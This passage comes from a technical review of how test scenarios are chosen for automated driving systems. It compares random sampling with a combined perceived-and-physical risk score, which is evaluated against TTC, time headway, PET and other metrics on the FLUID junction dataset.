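A variety rule misses differences that the developer's measure leaves out. The organisers of the 2025 competition measured variety by the roads' average curvature and found no clear difference between the tools. By that measure, two roads with the same curves are alike, even if one is wet and the other dry.

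Choosing tests at random from recorded traffic requires no theory about where failures lie. It can find any fault that the recordings and the simulator can reproduce, and its results need no importance weights. But finding rare faults this way takes many tests.

### Combined risk scores

Broader risk scores still focus on traffic but use more information about it. In *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) multiply two maps of the area around a vehicle to get a risk score. One map estimates where the vehicle may go, and it reaches further ahead at higher speeds and spreads out in bends. The other estimates how bad a collision would be at each point, using the mass and speed of nearby vehicles. The maps are slow to compute, so the researchers trained a network to predict the score from a few moments of recorded movement.

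The comparison with TTC used 1/TTC, which is higher for more dangerous scenes and zero when no collision lies ahead. Its median was zero, so at least half the scenarios had no risk as measured by TTC. The median of the combined score was 7.41. Part of that difference comes from a constant in the cost formula that keeps the score above zero even when nothing is moving. A score above zero therefore doesn't show that TTC missed a danger.

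The better evidence comes from a test on FLUID, a set of recordings from busy junctions with traffic lights in which researchers had labelled the dangerous events. The table's first column gives the chance that a score ranks a random dangerous sample above a random safe one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Score | Dangerous sample ranked higher | Dangerous among the top 100 | Dangerous among the top 1,000 |
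|---|---|---|---|
| Combined risk score | 79% | 95% | 80% |
| PODAR, an earlier risk score | 73% | 89% | 77% |
| Time headway, the gap divided by the ego vehicle's speed | 68% | 98% | 73% |
| Post-encroachment time (PET) | 50% | 67% | 58% |
| Required deceleration | 49% | 72% | 59% |

The combined score was the best overall, although time headway did slightly better for the top 100. PET and required deceleration ranked the samples no better than guessing. This is surprising for PET, which was designed for crossing traffic. How Xiong and colleagues calculated these metrics, or how the labels define danger, may have contributed. The test did not include TTC.

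The labels also describe conflicts between human drivers. Xiong and colleagues did not run an automated system on the scenes they selected, so the test measures how well the score finds dangerous traffic but not how well it finds system failures. The score's inputs are the road map and the movements of road users, so, like TTC, it misses faults that depend on an object's appearance.
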